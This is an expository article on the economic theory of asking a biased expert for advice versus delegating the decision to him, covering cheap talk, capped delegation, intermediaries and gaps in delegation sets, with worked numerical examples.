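# Asking a Biased Expert for Advice or Letting the Expert Decide: Communication versus Delegation

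## What is the choice between asking for advice and handing over the decision?

Suppose the owner of a company has to decide how much to invest in a new regional plant. The right amount depends on local demand, which the manager of the regional division knows well and she does not. The manager also likes big plants, so he would build somewhat more than she would whatever the demand. She can ask him how strong demand is and then set the budget herself, or she can let him set it. Economists study this choice as the problem of communication versus delegation. It arises whenever the party with the right to decide knows less than another party with different aims. A legislature faces it with its expert committees, as does the user of an AI system that has better information and an objective of its own.

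The manager's preference for size has some basis in fact. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) use the same example of an owner and a manager who loves to invest. They cite ample anecdotal evidence that managers build empires, investing more than their superiors would want.

### The model

Call the owner the principal and the manager the agent. The fact that only he observes is the state, written θ, a number between 0 and 1. The decision is the action, written y. If one unit stands for ten million dollars, a state of 0.3 means that the plant which is best for the owner costs three million. Her payoff is

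−(y − θ)²

and his is

−(y − θ − b)².

The number b is the bias. Her payoff is highest, at zero, when the action equals the state, and his is highest when the action exceeds the state by b. With a bias of 0.1, he wants a plant that costs one million more than her ideal, whatever the market. The conflict is mild because both want a bigger plant when demand is stronger and disagree only about how big it should be.

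Economists call payoffs of this shape quadratic losses. Because the formula squares the error, missing the ideal by two million causes four times the loss of missing it by one million. Squaring also makes the loss from uncertainty easy to calculate. A principal who is unsure of the state does best by choosing the average of the states she still thinks possible, and her expected loss is then the variance of the state, the usual measure of spread. If she knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, she picks 0.5 and expects to lose 1/12, or about 0.083.

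The standard worked case in this literature is the uniform-quadratic example, which assumes equally likely states, quadratic losses and a constant bias. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, attribute its popularity to its tractability. In the basic version, the agent knows the state exactly, and both parties know the bias and how likely each state is.

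### Four arrangements

The principal can organise the decision in four ways, which differ in who moves when and in what she has to promise.

| Arrangement | Order of moves | What the principal must promise |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | She picks an action knowing only the odds. | Nothing |
| Cheap talk | He observes the state and sends a message; she then picks an action. | Nothing |
| Full delegation | She hands over the decision; he observes the state and picks any action he likes. | Not to overrule him |
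| Constrained delegation | She fixes a set of permitted actions; he observes the state and picks one of them. | Not to overrule him, and not to change the set |

Deciding alone is mostly a benchmark. When advice is free, the principal has no reason to refuse it, since she can always ignore it. Deciding alone becomes a realistic option once the agent can charge for his services, so *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets* (Foerster and Habermacher, 2025) includes it in its model of a multinational's headquarters and its subsidiary.

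Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, nobody can check it and it binds nobody. The manager's memo on market conditions is cheap talk if the owner cannot audit it. A memo with verifiable sales figures attached would not be cheap talk, because the manager could withhold figures but could not invent them.

Most firms practise constrained delegation. Alonso and Matouschek describe companies in which division managers decide on investments that affect the daily running of their division, but not on those that affect the future of the whole firm. In other companies, managers approve projects up to a certain cost and their superiors decide on anything larger. Theorists call the permitted actions the delegation set. If the set has no gaps, such as every budget between two and seven million, the arrangement is called interval delegation, and an interval with only an upper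 limit is a cap. At one extreme, full delegation, the set contains every action. At the other, the superior decides alone and the set contains only one.

### Why she cannot simply believe him

Suppose the owner took every report at face value. In state 0.3 the manager would like a plant of size 0.4, so he would report 0.4 and get it. She knows his bias and could subtract 0.1 from whatever he says, but then he would report 0.5. The same problem arises with any code that lets her work out the exact state from his message, because he would prefer to send the message that belongs to a state 0.1 higher.

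Wolitzky (2024) works through a small example in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. Demand can be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the manager's bias is 3/16. If the owner believed the manager, an honest report when demand is 0 would lead to an action of 0, which is 3/16 away from the manager's ideal. Reporting 1/4 would lead to an action only 1/16 away, so he lies. If the bias were below 1/8, he would tell the truth, because even the smallest exaggeration would overshoot his ideal by more than honesty falls short of it. With fine enough steps between demand levels, he would again gain by exaggerating slightly. When demand can take any value in a range, full honesty fails for any positive bias.

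Vague advice can be credible even when precise advice is not. In the uniform-quadratic example with a bias of 0.1, if the manager can say only "demand is low" or "demand is high", he can say "low" in states below 0.3 and "high" in states above. On hearing "low", the owner picks the middle of the lower range, 0.15, and on hearing "high", she picks the middle of the upper range, 0.65. In state 0.3, the manager's ideal is 0.4, exactly halfway between these two actions, so he is indifferent. He prefers 0.15 in any lower state and 0.65 in any higher state, so he has no wish to misreport. He could exaggerate only by a large amount, which would give him a bigger plant than even he wants.

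Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that under standard assumptions, the agent in any equilibrium divides the possible states into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval contains the true state. In an equilibrium, neither the agent giving advice nor the person responding to it would gain by changing only their own behavior. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

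In the uniform-quadratic example, each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. Reports of strong demand are therefore the vaguest. This makes sense, since a manager who favours size would most like to make those reports. The same rule limits how many intervals fit between 0 and 1. A bias of 0.01 leaves room for seven, 0.05 for three and 0.1 for two. At 0.25 or above, only one fits, and because it covers every state, the owner learns nothing from the report.

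These numbers are upper limits. There is always an equilibrium in which the manager babbles and the owner ignores him, and there may be others with fewer intervals than the maximum. Theorists usually assume that the parties reach the most informative equilibrium because, as Crawford and Sobel show under somewhat stronger assumptions, both sides prefer it before the manager has seen the state. Although the vagueness is his doing, the manager also loses from it. With quadratic losses, the owner's uncertainty lowers his expected payoff exactly as much as hers, and his slanted reporting does not get him a larger plant on average, since she allows for it. He would be better off if he could bind himself to tell the truth, but he cannot do so under cheap talk.

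### Loss of information and loss of control

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, describe the principal's choice as a trade-off between losing control by delegating and losing information by asking for advice. They trace this framing to Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1992 work.

The loss of information is the principal's loss from strategic advice that conveys less than the agent knows. After hearing "high" in the example above, the owner knows only that the state lies between 0.3 and 1. Her choice of 0.65 is right on average but can be off by up to 0.35 in either direction. With quadratic losses, her loss of information is the variance of the state that remains after she hears the message, averaged over the possible messages.

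Loss of control is the principal's loss from having the agent take his preferred action instead of hers. Under full delegation, the manager uses everything he knows, but the plant is always too large by exactly b. Her loss is therefore b² in every state, no matter how little she knew beforehand. With vague advice, the plant is sometimes too large and sometimes too small, and these errors cancel on average.

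Constrained delegation combines loss of control with loss of information. If the owner caps the plant size at 0.7, a manager with a bias of 0.1 builds his ideal plant in states up to 0.6, and the owner bears the loss of control. In any higher state the manager builds at the cap, so the plant is the same size whether the state is 0.65 or 0.95, and his knowledge of the difference goes unused. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, describe the general dilemma that the principal can use the agent's information only by giving him discretion, which the agent will use to tilt the decision his way.

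### No payments, and a promise

The basic comparison assumes that the owner cannot pay the manager to be honest or fine him for building too much. Alonso and Matouschek note that payments tied to advice or decisions are difficult or impossible to arrange in many settings. Leaving them out also isolates the question of who should decide. However, results that depend on this restriction need not hold where such payments are possible.

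The parties also cannot rely on a contract that says "build whatever size demand justifies", because to enforce it a court would have to establish what demand was. Krishna and Morgan assume that no contract can depend directly on the state, because an outsider may be unable to verify it even after the fact. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, go further and assume that the parties cannot describe the possible projects in advance, so the contract can settle only who will have the right to choose. Constrained delegation requires a little more, because the principal must be able to say beforehand which actions are off limits. For example, a spending limit is easier to write into a contract than a ban on imprudent projects.

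The choice also depends on whether the principal can commit, that is, bind herself now to a rule she may later want to break. Under cheap talk she cannot. Once she has heard the advice, she does whatever then looks best to her, and the agent chooses his words accordingly. Delegation assumes that she can commit and will not overrule the agent, even when she would like to. If a manager with a known bias of 0.1 chooses a plant of size 0.4, his choice reveals that the state is 0.3, and the owner would then like to cut the budget to 0.3. If he expected her to do so, he would not choose 0.4, and the two would be back to cheap talk.

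Asking for advice and delegating differ only in whether the principal makes a promise. Bengt Holmström made the point in 1984, in a passage that Alonso and Matouschek quote. A principal who delegates is in effect asking the agent what he knows and promising beforehand how she will use the answer. Under full delegation, she promises to follow his recommendation exactly. Under a cap, she promises to follow it up to a limit. Making such a promise believable is a separate and serious problem, since the owner of a firm normally keeps the legal right to step in.

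### Where the two theories came from

The economic study of authority goes back at least to a 1951 paper by Herbert Simon, which Aghion and Tirole quote. Simon said that a boss has authority over a worker if the worker lets the boss choose what he does within a limited range, which Simon called the worker's "area of acceptance". A delegation set nearly reverses these roles, because the subordinate chooses and the superior sets the range. Aghion and Tirole added a distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. An ill-informed owner who signs whatever her manager puts in front of her has formal authority but not real authority.

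Holmström posed the delegation problem in its modern form in 1977 and returned to it in *On The Theory of Delegation*, which circulated as a discussion paper in 1980 and appeared in print in 1984. Later writers disagree about how much of it he solved. Ball and Gao credit him with solving the uniform-quadratic example. Alonso and Matouschek say he proved that a best delegation set exists, considering only sets without gaps, and left open what it looks like. Their 2008 paper, *Optimal delegation*, takes up that question for a principal who cannot commit to payments.

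The theory of advice began separately, with Thomas Schelling's observation in 1960 that talk with no direct effect on payoffs works very differently when the parties' interests are shared than when they are opposed. According to Wolitzky, thinking about the cases in between led to Crawford and Sobel's model. Their paper and Holmström's cite each other, but for some time research on delegation, where the principal can make promises, developed in parallel with research on advice, where the principal can't. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared delegation and advice in one model to see which serves the principal better.

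## When does handing over the decision beat asking for advice?

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein showed that the principal should hand over the decision unless her conflict with the agent is too large relative to her uncertainty. The result is stronger in the uniform-quadratic example, where full delegation is better than cheap talk whenever cheap talk can convey any information, as Liang restates it in *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*.

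When the expert's bias is small, the principal does better by letting him decide than by asking for his advice. A less biased expert does give better advice, and asking for it lets her keep control. But as his bias shrinks, her loss from letting him decide falls much faster than her loss from relying on his advice.

### The calculation

Full delegation costs the owner b². The loss from advice takes a little more work. Suppose the manager's advice divides the range from 0 to 1 into N intervals. Since each is longer than the one below it by 4b and the lengths add up to 1, the shortest has length

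1/N − 2(N−1)b.

This number must be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. In the most informative equilibrium, N is the largest whole number that satisfies this condition.

When the owner hears that the state lies in an interval of length ℓ, her expected loss is the variance within that interval, ℓ²/12. The state falls in this interval with probability ℓ, so the interval adds ℓ³/12 to her overall expected loss. Summing over all N intervals gives

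1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose if all the intervals had the same length. The second is the extra loss from their unequal lengths. With a bias of 0.1 and two intervals, for example, the formula gives a loss of 1/48 + 0.01, or about 0.031, compared with 0.01 under delegation.

The owner loses more by asking for advice than by letting the manager decide whenever the advice distinguishes at least two intervals. With two intervals, (N²−1)/3 equals 1, so the second term of the loss from asking is b², the same as the whole loss from delegation. With more intervals, the second term is larger. The first term is always positive, so the total loss from asking exceeds b² in both cases.

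Once b reaches 1/4, the manager's advice conveys no information, so her expected loss is 1/12 whether she asks him or decides alone. Delegating gives her a smaller expected loss as long as b is below 1/√12, or about 0.289. Between 0.25 and 0.289, she therefore gains by letting him decide even though his advice is worthless to her. She should keep the decision only when b is above 0.289.

| Bias b | Intervals in the advice | Loss from full delegation | Loss from advice | Loss from deciding alone | Best for the principal |
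|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0833 | Full delegation |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0100 | 0.0308 | 0.0833 | Full delegation |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0400 | 0.0608 | 0.0833 | Full delegation |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.0729 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | Full delegation |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.1225 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | Deciding alone |

The square root of a loss gives the typical size of the error. If one unit again stands for $10 million, a manager with a bias of 0.01 builds a plant that costs $100,000 more than the owner would like. If the owner asks him for advice and sets the budget herself, she typically misses her ideal by about $575,000. At a bias of 0.2, the two errors are proportionally closer, with $2 million under delegation and about $2.5 million with advice.

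The manager also prefers delegation, at every level of bias, because he then gets exactly the plant he wants. When the bias is below 0.289, the two therefore agree on who should decide, even though they want different plants.

### Why a small bias does so much damage to advice

When the bias b is small, the owner's loss is close to b/3 if she asks for advice and b² if she delegates. Halving the bias therefore cuts her loss from delegation to a quarter, but her loss from advice only to about half. The loss from advice is roughly 1/(3b) times the loss from delegation, or about 33 times when the bias is 0.01.

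The loss is about b/3 because advice gets finer only slowly as the bias shrinks. N intervals fit only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1, so the number of intervals is roughly 1/√(2b), and the bias has to fall to a quarter of its size for that number to double. With this value of N, each of the two terms in the formula for the loss is about b/6, and together they make b/3.

Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, uses a convenient set of biases for which the boundaries between intervals are simple squares. For example, when the bias is 0.02, the manager has five possible reports, with boundaries at 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64. His most precise report places the state within a range of 0.04, while his vaguest report covers 0.64 to 1. On hearing the vaguest report, the owner builds a plant of size 0.82 and may be wrong by up to 0.18, nine times the manager's bias.

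The expert can't be more precise, even though he wants to mislead her by only 0.02, because each interval has to be 0.08 longer than the one below it. At each boundary he must be indifferent between the report below and the report above, and because he would like a slightly bigger plant, this requires the upper interval to be longer. These differences add up, so if he tried to use fifty intervals, each about as long as his bias, the fiftieth would have to be 3.92 longer than the first, nearly four times the entire range of states.

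Delegation has no such accumulation, because the manager shifts each decision by only b. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016), in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*, explain the intuition that the distortion in the information is an order of magnitude larger than the distortion in the decision.

The comparison even uses the best case for advice, in which the parties reach the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium. Delegation has only one equilibrium. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) counts this as a practical advantage of delegation, since people who rely on advice may end up in an uninformative equilibrium that neither side can leave on its own.

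### Risk aversion

The ranking does not depend on quadratic losses. Suppose all states are still equally likely, and each party's loss depends only on the distance between the action and his or her ideal. If that loss rises at a constant or increasing rate with distance, the owner still picks the middle of each interval, and the manager still compares distances when he chooses a report. The intervals therefore stay the same, and only the owner's loss from a given error changes.

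The least favourable case for delegation is a loss equal to the size of the error, so that an error of two million is twice as bad as an error of one million. The expected loss is then b under delegation and 1/8 + 2b² under advice with two intervals. Advice is worse by 2(b − 1/4)², which is positive except at b = 1/4, where the advice stops conveying anything. Advice with three or more intervals is also worse than delegation. So even a principal who has no special dislike of large errors should delegate whenever the agent's advice would be informative.

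A principal who especially dislikes large errors has a further reason to delegate. The manager's overshoot is the same in every state, while the principal's own errors after hearing vague advice vary in size. The 2000 version of *Authority and Communication in Organizations* says that the benefits of delegation depend partly on the principal's risk aversion. The more she dislikes large errors, the more bias she should accept before deciding for herself. If her loss is the distance itself, she should delegate up to a bias of 0.25. The limit rises to 0.289 if her loss is the squared distance, and to about 0.334 if it is the fourth power of the distance.

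Caution can favor delegation in this model because the principal doesn't know the state, which makes deciding for herself risky. The agent removes that risk but adds a predictable bias. A principal who hates large errors will accept quite a lot of predictable bias to avoid them.

### Uncertainty and the odds

With quadratic losses, a principal who decides alone has an expected loss equal to the variance of the state, whatever the state's distribution. So she does better by delegating than by deciding alone exactly when the agent's bias is smaller than the standard deviation, the square root of that variance. The figure of 0.289 is the standard deviation of a state that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

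Delegation is better only when the conflict is small relative to the owner's uncertainty. Take the manager with a bias of 0.1, who always wants to spend one million too much. If the owner knows only that the right budget is between zero and ten million, she should let him decide. Suppose instead she knows that it is between four and seven million, with every value in between equally likely. The standard deviation is then about $870,000, less than the million by which he would overshoot, so she does better to set the budget at 5.5 million herself. Asking him for advice would not help either, because over so narrow a range his advice would be informative only if his bias were below 0.075.

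Dilmé's result also holds when some states are more likely than others, provided that every state in the range is possible and the likelihood changes smoothly from one state to the next. Each party's payoff must be smooth, with a single peak at that party's ideal action, and both parties must want a higher action in a higher state. Under these conditions, when the bias is small, the loss from advice is still proportional to the bias and the loss from delegation to its square. Dilmé notes that this extends the earlier finding by Dessein and by Marco Ottaviani to a general set of payoffs.

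The reason is that intervals become short as the bias shrinks, and a smooth distribution is almost flat within a short interval. The distribution still affects how much the owner loses. If strong demand is more likely than weak demand, she expects the state to lie in the upper part of any interval she hears about and picks a somewhat higher action. That action is closer to what the manager wants, so he can be more precise. When the likelihood rises from zero in proportion to the state, Dilmé's formula gives a loss of about 0.27b, compared with 0.33b when all states are equally likely. When b is small, both losses are much larger than the b² she loses by delegating.

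But the argument shows only that delegation beats advice when the bias is small enough. It does not give a cutoff like 1/4, and with other odds, advice can be both informative and better than delegation for some biases.

The smoothness requirement also matters. In Wolitzky's example with only four demand levels, a manager with a bias b below 1/8 tells the truth, so the owner loses nothing by asking for advice, whereas she would lose b² by delegating.

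A choice between only a few actions can have a similar effect. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) finds that when the principal must accept or reject a project, advice and delegation are equivalent if the agent's bias is small and she has no information of her own. A small disagreement is not enough to make her reject a project that he recommends. *Optimally Biased Expertise* points out that if she can instead choose any amount, even the slightest disagreement makes her want to adjust his recommendation. He anticipates the adjustment, so his advice becomes vague.

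Dominguez Martinez and Sloof list some further assumptions behind the theorem: the principal knows the expert's bias, the expert knows the state exactly, and the principal has no private information. If any of these fails, advice may be better than delegation. Advice may also be better if the principal can control how much the expert learns, as *Informational control and organizational design* shows.

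### When the bias differs from state to state

So far the manager has wanted to overspend by the same amount in every market, but real experts often agree with the principal about some cases and not others. The loss from full delegation is then the average of the squared bias, so it falls whenever the agent's preferred decision moves closer to the principal's in any state. But the same change sometimes makes advice worse.

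Dilmé's example is a central bank that informs private investors about the economy. The investors want to match current conditions. The bank wants them to stay closer to a long-run target, so it would like to make bad news sound better and good news sound worse. To prevent this, its reports must be vague about middling conditions and become more precise towards the extremes. If a new governor takes over whose preferences match the old one's in bad times but are closer to the investors' in good times, reports about good times become vaguer, while reports about bad times stay the same.

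The boundaries between intervals again explain this. When the governor has less desire to play down good news, the intervals shrink more slowly towards the top, so investors learn less about the best conditions. If the bias falls by the same proportion in every state, the reports instead become more precise everywhere.

A principal choosing an expert therefore benefits from any reduction in his bias if he will make the decision, but if he will only advise her, she has to consider where the reduction occurs.

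### Giving the decision to someone in between

At larger biases, full delegation is still better than advice, but the owner loses more. With a bias of 0.27 she loses 0.0729, not much less than the 0.0833 she loses by ignoring the manager. Dessein found that keeping a right of veto as a safeguard usually leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict is extreme. He also identified cases in which she does better to give the decision to an intermediary, who knows no more than she does but whose preferences lie between hers and the agent's. The intermediary listens to the agent and then decides.

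Suppose the owner appoints a head of operations whose bias toward big plants is 0.135, half the manager's. The manager's bias relative to him is then also 0.135, which is small enough for informative advice. If the owner asked the manager herself, he could not tell her anything. The manager reports "low" to the head of operations in states below 0.23 and "high" in states above, and the head of operations responds with plants of size 0.25 and 0.75. The vagueness of the report adds about 0.039 to the owner's loss, and the bias of the head of operations adds about 0.018. The total is 0.057, which is less than she would lose in any other arrangement considered so far.

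In the uniform-quadratic example, an intermediary helps only if the manager's bias b exceeds 1/6. Suppose the owner gives the decision to an intermediary whose bias is smaller than the manager's by a tiny amount x. Her loss from biased decisions falls by about 2bx. But the manager now has to advise someone who disagrees with him by x, and by the b/3 rule, the resulting vagueness adds about x/3 to her loss. The change therefore helps only if 2b is larger than 1/3, which means b is larger than 1/6. Below that point, the manager's bias does too little harm to justify losing any of his information to reduce it.

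An intermediary helps only slightly when the agent's bias is just above 1/6. At a bias of 0.2, the best intermediary has a bias of about 0.145 and lowers her loss from 0.040 to 0.038. The gain is greater for agents to whom she would otherwise barely be willing to delegate. An intermediary also makes some agents useful whom she should otherwise ignore. For example, if she can only ask a manager with a bias of 0.35 or let him decide, she should ignore him and decide alone, with a loss of 0.083. With an intermediary halfway between them, her loss is slightly lower, at 0.082. An intermediary can help only up to a bias of 1/√8, or about 0.354.

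The head of operations, however, faces the same choice as the owner did, between asking the manager for advice and letting him decide. The manager's bias relative to the head of operations is only 0.135, so by Dessein's theorem the head of operations would rather hand over the decision, which gives him a loss of 0.018 instead of the 0.039 from listening to advice. If he does hand it over, the manager builds the plant he wants and the owner's loss is back to 0.0729. The owner therefore has to forbid the head of operations to pass the decision on, and enforce the ban even though both he and the manager would like to evade it.

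The intermediary must also have the authority to decide. *Hierarchical cheap talk* studies chains of go-betweens who only pass messages to the decision-maker. As long as nobody randomises, such a chain cannot improve the information that reaches her. The head of operations is useful to the owner because he will act on what he hears, and the manager finds his response more acceptable than the owner's would be.

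Liang studies a go-between who can pass the decision on. A minister depends on a junior official who knows the state of the world, but she can reach him only through a senior official. She gives the senior a range of permitted budgets, and he can let the junior choose within that range or a narrower one. If the senior's bias lies between hers and the junior's, she can do as well as if she dealt with the junior directly. She only has to set the right upper limit on the budget, and the senior will pass the whole range on because he doesn't want to restrict the junior further.

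The minister cannot get this result with a senior whose bias lies outside that range. A senior more biased than the junior would rule out small budgets, which the minister wants available when little money is needed. A senior biased in the opposite direction would set the upper limit too low.

The more loyal of two officials should not always get the senior post. In Liang's model, the junior official learns the state and makes the final choice, so loyalty is valuable in that post too. When one official has a bias of 0.1, the minister should give the other the junior post only if the other official's bias is above about 0.33, because a very biased junior needs a loyal superior to hold him in check. If the other official's bias is only 0.2, she does better to give the junior post to the more loyal one.

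## How much discretion should the agent be given?

An owner whose manager has a large bias can let him decide within limits, instead of handing over the whole decision, ignoring him or appointing someone in between. In the uniform-quadratic example, the best limit is a cap on the size of the plant, set at 1 − b, where b is the manager's bias. A manager with a bias of 0.1 may spend up to $9 million, and one with a bias of 0.35 up to $6.5 million. The owner should leave him no choice only when the bias reaches 1/2.

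### Why every rule comes down to a set of permitted actions

Instead of setting a limit, the owner could ask for a report and commit to a formula that turns each possible report into a budget. Without payments, the formula gains her nothing, because a manager who knows it will send whichever report leads to the budget he likes best. She would get the same result by letting him choose directly from the budgets the formula can produce. Ball and Gao note that this equivalence holds for any deterministic rule, meaning one that always attaches the same action to the same message.

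Suppose she promises to subtract the manager's bias of 0.1 from whatever state he reports. He can usually undo this by exaggerating, but he cannot report a state above 1, so he can never get a decision above 0.9. Her formula therefore has the same effect as letting him decide up to a cap of 0.9, which is the best cap.

If payments were possible, the owner would also have to set a payment for each action, and she could charge the manager for large plants instead of forbidding them.

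The equivalence also means that a principal who can commit to a delegation set can reproduce any outcome of cheap talk in which nobody randomises, and any outcome she could reach through an intermediary. For example, with a bias of 0.1, the manager's advice led to a plant of either 0.15 or 0.65. If the owner had permitted only those two sizes, the manager would have chosen between them in exactly the same way. The best delegation set is therefore at least as good for the principal as any of these outcomes.

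### The best cap

Under a cap c, the manager builds his ideal plant, θ + b, in states up to c − b, and builds at the cap in all higher states. A small change in the cap matters only in the states where it binds. In those states, the owner wants the plant to be right on average, so the cap should equal the average state at which it binds:

c = (c − b + 1)/2, which gives c = 1 − b.

This cap binds in states above 1 − 2b. In lower states, which have probability 1 − 2b, the owner loses b². In the states where the cap binds, the error runs evenly from b too large to b too small, and its average square is b²/3. Her expected loss is

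(1 − 2b)b² + 2b(b²/3) = b² − 4b³/3.

| Bias b | Best cap | States in which he builds his ideal plant | Loss with the cap | Loss from full delegation | Loss from deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 80% | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 60% | 0.0293 | 0.0400 | 0.0833 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 46% | 0.0467 | 0.0729 | 0.0833 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 30% | 0.0653 | 0.1225 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

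This cap never makes the owner worse off than full delegation, because the plant is at most b from her ideal with the cap and always exactly b away without it. The cap reduces her loss by a fraction 4b/3, which is about 1% at a bias of 0.01 and 47% at a bias of 0.35, so it hardly matters when the manager is nearly loyal.

The cap is better than deciding alone by

(1 − 2b)²(1 + 4b)/12,

which is positive for every bias below 1/2. Full delegation stops being worthwhile much earlier, at 0.289. Even a manager with a bias of 0.35 wants a plant of only 0.35 when there is no demand, while an owner deciding alone would build 0.5. She can safely let him build less than that, because he will do so only when she would want a smaller plant too. The cap also does better than the head of operations who served as an intermediary. At a bias of 0.27, the owner lost 0.057 with his help, and she loses 0.047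 with the cap.

### Closer preferences, more discretion

The ally principle is that a principal should give more discretion to an agent whose preferences are closer to hers. It holds exactly in the uniform-quadratic example, since both the cap and the share of states in which the manager gets his way fall steadily as his bias grows. Ball and Gao find that, under certain conditions, the best cap also falls with more general payoffs and odds if the agent's bias rises in every state.

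Discretion should also grow with the principal's uncertainty. If every state between a lowest and a highest value is equally likely, the best cap is the highest value minus the bias, as long as the range is more than twice the bias. In the earlier example, the owner knows that the right budget is between four and seven million dollars, and her manager always wants to spend a million too much. She should let him spend up to six million, which reduces her typical error to about $745,000, from about $870,000 if she set the budget herself.

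### When the permitted range should have no gaps

A cap leaves every smaller action available, and the owner should not forbid any of these as well. Suppose she rules out plants between 0.40 and 0.44. A manager who would have built 0.41 now builds 0.40, which she prefers because his plants are larger than she wants. But a manager who would have built 0.43 now builds 0.44. When all states are equally likely, these shifts cancel on average, but they make the error more variable, which raises her expected loss because losses are quadratic. A gap of width g within the range he uses adds g³/12 to that loss.

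If high states are much less likely than low ones, the gap pulls the manager down more often than it pushes him up, and it may pay. Let f(θ) be the density, which measures how likely each state is. With quadratic losses and a constant bias, Ball and Gao's condition for an interval to be best is that

f′(θ)/f(θ) > −1/b.

The density must not fall too steeply. With a bias of 0.1, it can fall by up to roughly 10% for every $100,000 added to the right budget, and with a bias of 0.01, it can fall ten times as fast.

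Ball and Gao describe how economists arrived at such conditions. In 1991, Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano assumed equal odds but let the bias vary linearly with the state. In 2006, David Martimort and Aggey Semenov kept the bias constant and allowed other odds. Alonso and Matouschek then allowed any bias and any odds and found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, though still mainly for quadratic losses. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, extended the analysis to many other payoffs.

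### When a gap helps

Melumad and Shibano found that the best set of permitted actions can contain just two if the bias changes enough with the state. Consider a manager who has no preference for larger plants but dislikes extremes. On average he wants the same size as the owner, but his preferred size is only a quarter as far from the middle as hers. In state 0 he wants 0.375, and in state 1 he wants 0.625. If she lets him build what he likes, she loses 0.047. If she instead permits only the sizes 0.25 and 0.75, he picks the smaller plant in states below 0.5 and the larger one in states above, and her loss falls to 0.021. The restriction helps because it rules out the middling sizes he would otherwise choose, while he still picks the larger plant when she wants a larger one.

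More generally, if the manager moves k times as far as the owner would, the owner loses (1 − k)²/12 under full delegation. If only the two sizes are allowed, she loses 1/48 whatever k is. This restriction is better for her than full delegation exactly when k is below one half.

Alonso and Matouschek's test uses a quantity they call the backward bias. They scale the states so that the agent's ideal action rises in a straight line. For each state, they take the action the agent wants and subtract the average action the principal would want in that state and all lower ones. They then multiply the difference by the probability that the state is no higher. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates their finding that the best set has no gaps if the backward bias is strictly convex, meaning that its slope keeps increasing. For the manager with a constant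 bias, the backward bias is θ²/2 + bθ, which is convex. For the cautious manager, it is convex only if k exceeds one half.

Amador and Bagwell simplify their conditions for the case where the agent always wants more than the principal and the difference between their payoffs depends only on the action. If higher states are at least as likely as lower ones, a cap is best as long as the agent's payoff is at most twice as sharply curved as the principal's. This factor of two is equivalent to the cautious manager's one half, because an agent with a more sharply curved payoff adjusts his action less when the state changes.

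Gaps can also help when there are only a few possible states. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the manager has a bias of 0.6. Under full delegation the owner loses 0.36. If she permits only the sizes 0.1 and 1.1, she loses 0.01. When demand is 0, the manager's ideal is 0.6, halfway between the two sizes, so he is willing to build the smaller one. When demand is 1, he builds 1.1, which is larger than the owner would ever want. She accepts this because, if the top size were lower, he would choose it even when demand is 0.

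Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, work out the best sets of permitted options for any number of evenly spaced, equally likely states. They find that a slightly more biased agent usually does not get a smaller set. In the example, if the bias rises to 0.7, the best sizes become 0.2 and 1.2. The manager has as many options as before, and they are just as far apart, so the ally principle fails, even though the owner is worse off with a more biased manager. Anesi and Seidmann compare the gaps between permitted options to a judge's instructions to a jury. Jurors who are unsure whether a defendant committed murder may want to compromise by convicting on a lesser charge. The judge rules this out by telling them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence.

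Many sets with gaps are possible, so the best one is harder to find than the best cap. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, offer a way to check a candidate set. They describe the agent's behaviour under a delegation set as a series of escalators and stairs. On an escalator he takes his ideal action, which rises with the state, and on a stair he takes the same action over a range of states. An escalator must meet a stair without a jump, and one stair can follow another only at a state where he is indifferent between the two. Their theorem gives conditions under which a set of this kind is better than every other deterministic rule. It covers intervals, sets of a few separate actions and mixtures of the two. As an example of a set with gaps, they mention hospitals that offer volunteers a choice of fixed shifts.

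All these gaps come from the agent's preferences or the odds. A gap can also make an agent gather information he doesn't yet have, which is a separate problem.

### Rules that use chance

The owner could also let the manager request a plant above the cap on condition that its final size is partly random. Both dislike uncertainty, so this would work like a fine on large requests. But Ball and Gao report that Eugen Kováč and Tymofiy Mylovanov showed in 2009 that a principal who knows the odds cannot gain from such lotteries if losses are quadratic and a condition slightly weaker than Ball and Gao's own holds.

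The uniform-quadratic example shows why. Write L(θ) for the manager's own expected loss in state θ. Under any rule, random or not, the owner's expected loss equals

b² + average of L(θ) − b[L(1) − L(0)].

She therefore wants him to be satisfied in every state except the highest, state 1, where she wants him to be disappointed. However, she can't disappoint him in that state alone. If he typically ends up a distance r from his ideal in state 1, then in state θ he must end up at least r − (1 − θ) from his ideal in that state. Otherwise, he would do better in state 1 by making the request meant for state θ.

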